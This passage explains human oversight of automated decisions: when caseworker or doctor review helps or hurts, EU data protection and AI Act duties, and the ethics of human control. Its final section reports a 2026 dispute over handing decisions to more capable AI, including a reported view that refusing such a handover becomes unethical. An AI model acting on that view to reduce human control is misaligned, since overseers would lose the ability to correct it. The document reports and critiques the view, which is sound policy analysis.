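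If every case counts equally, review helps only when more than half of the overturned decisions were wrong. In the example, caseworkers overturned 340 decisions and were right in 150 of them, or 44 per cent, so review made the results worse. The panel can establish this by deciding only those 340 cases again, without knowing the machine's overall error rate.

The dermatology study shows why the machine alone belongs in the comparison. Its counts imply the following totals for the 736 decisions:

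| Who answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 |
| Doctors with the AI system | 128 |
| AI system alone | 92 |

Doctors did clearly better with the system than alone, but they failed as a check on it. They avoided 31 of its 92 errors (34 per cent) but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right (10.4 per cent). That is more than twice the break-even rate of 4.8 per cent, at which the errors they added would have equalled the errors they avoided. A hospital therefore can't cite doctors' better performance with the system as proof that they are catching its mistakes. The result doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the doctor, because the test used multiple-choice questions, and a doctor with a patient in the room can ask about symptoms that the system never received.

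The benefits office need not count both kinds of error equally, since wrongly stopping a family's income may be much worse than paying someone who isn't entitled to it. If the office treats a wrongful stop as three times as serious, the 150 corrections count as 450 and outweigh the 190 wrongful releases. The break-even rate rises to about 4.7 per cent, and the review is worth having. The office should choose the weight before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that justifies what it already does.

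Reviewing fewer cases can help more than reviewing them all. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, found human judgement most valuable in ambiguous cases. Suppose half of the benefits system's 500 errors fall among the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. If caseworkers check only those, with the same catch rate and the same 2 per cent of wrongful overturning, they correct 75 errors and add 15, so the total falls from 500 to 440. The same 467 hours would now allow 28 minutes per case, so they would probably catch more than 30 per cent of the errors. The other 9,000 families would still need a way to ask for a review, because 250 of them have wrongly lost their money in decisions whose confidence scores are too high to prompt a check.

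## Reconciling human control with privacy and ethics

Human control and privacy often support each other. If the hypothetical benefits office checks only its 1,000 least certain decisions instead of all 10,000, reviewers no longer read the bank statements of the other 9,000 families. A reviewer who sees only the four relevant documents will probably find a mistake faster than one who has to search through 60. Hiding an applicant's name and photograph protects the applicant's privacy and removes two possible sources of prejudice. A log of who opened each file helps to show whether a review took place, and can expose an employee who looked up a neighbour.

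Human control conflicts with privacy when a reviewer has to read personal data that a machine could have processed without anyone seeing it, or when an organisation keeps records to prove that the review happened. Checking a system for bias may require data on race or health, and measuring how well reviewers work means monitoring employees. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act leaves data protection law in force in all these situations but makes a specific allowance for bias checks.

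### What a reviewer needs to see

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Organisations tend to remember the limit but overlook the requirement that data be adequate. A caseworker who sees only a fraud score has too little data to review a stopped benefit payment, so the office can't cite minimisation as a reason to withhold the claimant's payslip. The need for a review doesn't justify opening the claimant's whole file either.

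The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends screens that mask sensitive data a reviewer doesn't strictly need. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for those institutions and doesn't establish legal compliance, but any organisation can borrow from it.

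Nobody knows in advance which details will matter. A medical letter is irrelevant to most disputes about income, but it may explain why a claimant missed a deadline. The benefits office could hide such letters by default and let caseworkers open them after typing a reason. If caseworkers open them in nine cases out of ten, the default view is too narrow. If they never do, the office should have someone reread 50 cases with the full file, because the caseworkers may be too rushed to look.

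Masking doesn't remove the discomfort of having another person read one's letter. Someone in a small town may prefer to have a letter about a miscarriage processed by a machine rather than by a clerk whose children go to the same school as theirs. The office could let claimants ask for a reviewer from another branch, which would take little effort and keep the human review.

### How long to keep the proof

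The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. These duties start at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

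The GDPR lets organisations keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of months. An organisation therefore needs a reason for every month beyond the AI Act's minimum, and the best reason is usually that someone may still challenge the decision. If claimants have 12 months to appeal and a hearing takes up to three more, deleting the log after six months could destroy evidence they need. The organisation could easily justify keeping the log for 15 months, but not for ten years just in case it proves useful.

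An office can prove human oversight while recording little information about the claimant. An IAPP article lists the evidence as a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. None of this requires copying a medical letter into the log, which can refer to "document 14, version 2" in the claim file. The version number matters because someone may later correct the document, and an investigator needs to know what the caseworker saw. The office must also keep the file for at least as long as the log so that investigators can find the document.

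The AI Act's six-month minimum covers logs that the system generates automatically. A caseworker's typed reasons may fall outside it, so the office's retention policy should mention them separately. The policy should cover both approvals and overrides, because an auditor who reads only the overrides sees only the cases where a caseworker noticed a problem. The EDPS checklist recommends sampling different kinds of outcome, and gives 10 per cent of the logs as an example rate. After the 15 months, the office can delete the individual entries and keep the totals.

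### Using sensitive data to check for bias

A reviewer can't tell from one file whether a system refuses members of an ethnic group more often than others. Someone has to compare results across groups, which may require data that the organisation would normally have no right to hold. The GDPR prohibits the use of data on race, health, religion and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. The list doesn't include sex or age, so checking for gender bias is legally simpler.

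The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems an exception for bias checks. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The preamble explains that a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. An organisation may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and it meets six conditions:

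- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and strong security measures protect the data, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
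- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities asked for strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to National Law Review. The final text largely follows that advice. For the organisations it newly covers, the suspected bias must also be likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

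The ban on sharing appears to rule out the easiest method, sending the data to a specialist firm. The benefits office could instead run the firm's test on its own computers and send the firm only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. It should also set a deletion date before it starts, because if the test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct and only that date will end the storage.

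Caseworkers should never see the data used for the test. The office could collect ethnicity on a separate, voluntary form and store it apart from the claim file. The comparison may be unreliable if many people decline to answer, especially if the people the office treats worst are the least willing to answer because they distrust it.

Article 4a permits these newly covered organisations to check for bias but does not require them to. A benefits office can therefore decline to collect the data, citing privacy, and never learn that its system stops one group's payments twice as often as others'. Legislators should require the check for systems that decide on income, housing or healthcare.

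### Measuring reviewers without spying on them

The EDPS checklist recommends recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond to simulated errors, how often they disagree with each other, and how they decide without the system. These records are employees' personal data, which the GDPR also protects. Before using a high-risk system at work, a deployer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The law firm Steptoe adds that the deployer must follow EU and national procedures for doing so. AI that an employer buys to rate its reviewers may also be high-risk, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that evaluate workers' performance.

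An employer should measure results before it monitors behaviour. Planted errors are a better test of a review than a webcam, and a caseworker who knows that the office times every file can leave one open without reading it. Individual scores are less reliable when each caseworker sees only a few planted errors. If the office spreads 50 among four caseworkers, each gets 12 or 13, and chance could easily explain why one catches six and another catches four. The office can report the team's figure to managers and give individual results only to the person concerned.

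Statistics on individual staff can also lead to blaming the wrong people. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Ranking advisers by override rate would have made those who were following orders look careless.

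The office should therefore use test results to change workloads, training and screens, and tell staff beforehand what would lead it to examine one person's work. Approving 200 files in ten minutes would be a fair reason. The checklist also recommends that reviewers be able to stop a system without fear of reprisal. They are unlikely to stop it if a manager can use every false alarm against them.

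### A hospital decides who may see a flagged record

A hypothetical hospital receives 2,000 referrals to its heart clinic each month. An AI system sorts them by urgency and flags 120 that it is unsure about, which go to a cardiologist. A patient's full record may go back 30 years and include psychiatric notes or an abortion. Assume that the system is high-risk and that the AI Act's duties already apply. The hospital sets these limits:

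| Person | What they can see | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| First cardiologist | Referral letter, heart tests, medicines, age and sex, with a code instead of a name | Until they decide |
| Second cardiologist, for the 40 most serious cases | The same, without the first cardiologist's answer | Until they decide |
| Complaints officer | The review log and the parts of the record that the complaint concerns | While the complaint is open |
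| Oversight lead | Monthly totals and log entries without patients' names | 30 months |
| Bias analyst | A coded table of ethnicity, urgency and later diagnosis | Until the hospital corrects the bias or the test's end date, whichever comes first |

The two cardiologists judge independently, which the EDPS calls a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle". The log is kept for 30 months because patients of this hospital have two years to complain and an investigation can take another six months. The medical record is kept longer, under separate rules.

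Masking is imperfect. A medicine list that includes lithium suggests a psychiatric condition, but the cardiologist needs to see it because lithium can affect the heart. Cardiologists can also open any hidden section by giving a reason. If they do this in one viewing out of ten, the 160 monthly viewings expose 16 extra sections, while unrestricted access would expose the complete histories of all 120 patients.

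The hospital also has to look at some of the 1,880 referrals that the system didn't flag, because it may be confidently wrong. This exposes patients whose records nobody would otherwise have reviewed:

| Unflagged referrals checked each month | Patients exposed each year | Mistakes that could remain, if the checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 720 | Up to about 94 a year |
| 188 (10 per cent) | 2,256 | Up to about 30 a year |

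With the larger sample, a cardiologist reads part of the record of 1,536 more people, but the hospital can be much more confident that the system isn't missing urgent heart conditions. This loss of privacy is justified because a missed case could be fatal and the cardiologists see only the masked view. It would not be justified for a system that allocates parking permits, where an error would do much less harm.

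### Testing the moral case for human control

Most national strategies promise ethical AI, but that doesn't settle how much a person should decide. The government documents Saheb analysed link human supervision with dignity, autonomy and personal accountability. They also state that autonomy should not take precedence over justice or society's general well-being. A government can therefore accept the moral case for human control and still limit that control when it harms people.

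The argument from dignity is that a person should not lose their income or freedom without another person considering their circumstances. It is most persuasive when the decision involves a judgement of character, such as whether a prisoner has changed. But a caseworker who spends two minutes on a claim before approving its refusal shows the claimant little respect. The argument therefore supports giving people a chance to be heard by someone who listens, rather than just having an official sign the decision.

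Many people want a human to take responsibility for what a machine does because the machine can't feel guilt, lose its job or explain itself to a victim's family. This is a good reason to name someone who answers for the system, but having a junior employee approve every output is a poor way to do it, since that person may take the blame for a manager's choices. The EDPS recommends asking why the alerts and procedures made a mistake likely, not only why the operator failed to stop it.

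**Contestability** gives the clearest practical reason for human control. A person can consider circumstances that the system doesn't record, but this only helps if they have the power to change the decision. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. People also need to know that there is a decision to contest, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that they are often unaware that AI is affecting them. This argument supports notifying people, giving them reasons and offering an effective appeal, but it doesn't require a person to make the first decision.

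The argument from **democratic authority** is that people should be able to vote out whoever governs them. It applies mainly to those who choose a system's aims. Caseworkers are not elected, and one who overrides the system whenever they dislike the law weakens democratic control. Parliament or an accountable minister should decide how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable and be able to end the programme. However, human control at the top does not guarantee justice. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts from 2016 to 2019 by comparing income records. According to the EDPS, targets that rewarded volume led many employees to process the debt notices without proper review.

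### When human control makes things worse

People can be biased and inconsistent. Two caseworkers may treat the same claim differently, and one may be harsher at some times of day than at others. An automated system can apply one rule to everyone, but if the rule is wrong, it repeats the same mistake every time. A claimant refused by a prejudiced caseworker may do better with another, but running the system again will probably produce the same refusal. Consistency is therefore valuable only if someone checks the rule.

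Delay is easier to deal with because it usually hurts people only when it holds up a decision in their favor. The benefits system could release payments immediately but wait for a caseworker before stopping one. The hospital's system could move a patient up the list immediately but require a cardiologist's approval to move one down. Moving one patient up pushes others back, so the hospital would still have to watch the whole list.

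The most serious objection is that human review can produce worse results than the machine alone, as it did in the dermatology study. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do. The EDPS cites a warning by legal scholars that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human slowness and bias added to a machine's inflexibility.

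If a hospital found that requiring doctors to approve a system's diagnoses caused dozens of extra errors, it could hardly defend the requirement as respect for patients. It should let the system diagnose and have doctors examine patients, explain the result and discuss treatment. But the hospital would need good evidence that the system is more accurate on its own. Such evidence is easier to get for skin cancer, which a biopsy can confirm, than for hiring, where no test can show that an applicant deserved the job. A hiring tool may seem accurate only because it reproduces past managers' choices. A system can also be accurate on average but perform poorly for a small group.

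Human control can harm the reviewers too. The EDPS gives the example of content moderators who must judge violent images or child abuse material within seconds, often without psychological support. Its checklist recommends a maximum workload and breaks after distressing decisions. Where software can reliably block known images, requiring a person to look at each one does more harm than good.

The European Data Protection Supervisor argues that organisations should reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, rather than rely on human review, because a reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate. Human approval of each decision is therefore most useful when the system is sound but the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks.

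### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI that is far more capable than they are. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to such systems. Extending the argument from accuracy, they believe that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. The article relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how widespread the view is.

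Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

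Rival executives rejected the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

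Amodei responded that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", almost the same words Altman used. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He had mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thought people might need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors.

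Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). In his view, they repeated slogans about human control without making different products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

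Those remarks are compatible with his denial if "life-critical cases" means tasks such as driving. The executives' stated positions on governance are close. Their companies all sell products that automate more work, and each has a commercial reason to present its own approach as the responsible one. Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before.

Both sides understate how hard it is to separate a task from governance. A system given the task of sorting heart referrals can end up deciding whether younger patients should go first, which is governance, if nobody examines the pattern in its rankings. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. They might then keep the legal right to overrule AI but lose the ability to exercise that right.

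A legislature that lets AI make a class of decisions should therefore make sure it can take those decisions back. It could have the permission expire after three years unless legislators vote to renew it, and require the agency to keep enough staff who regularly do the work without the system.
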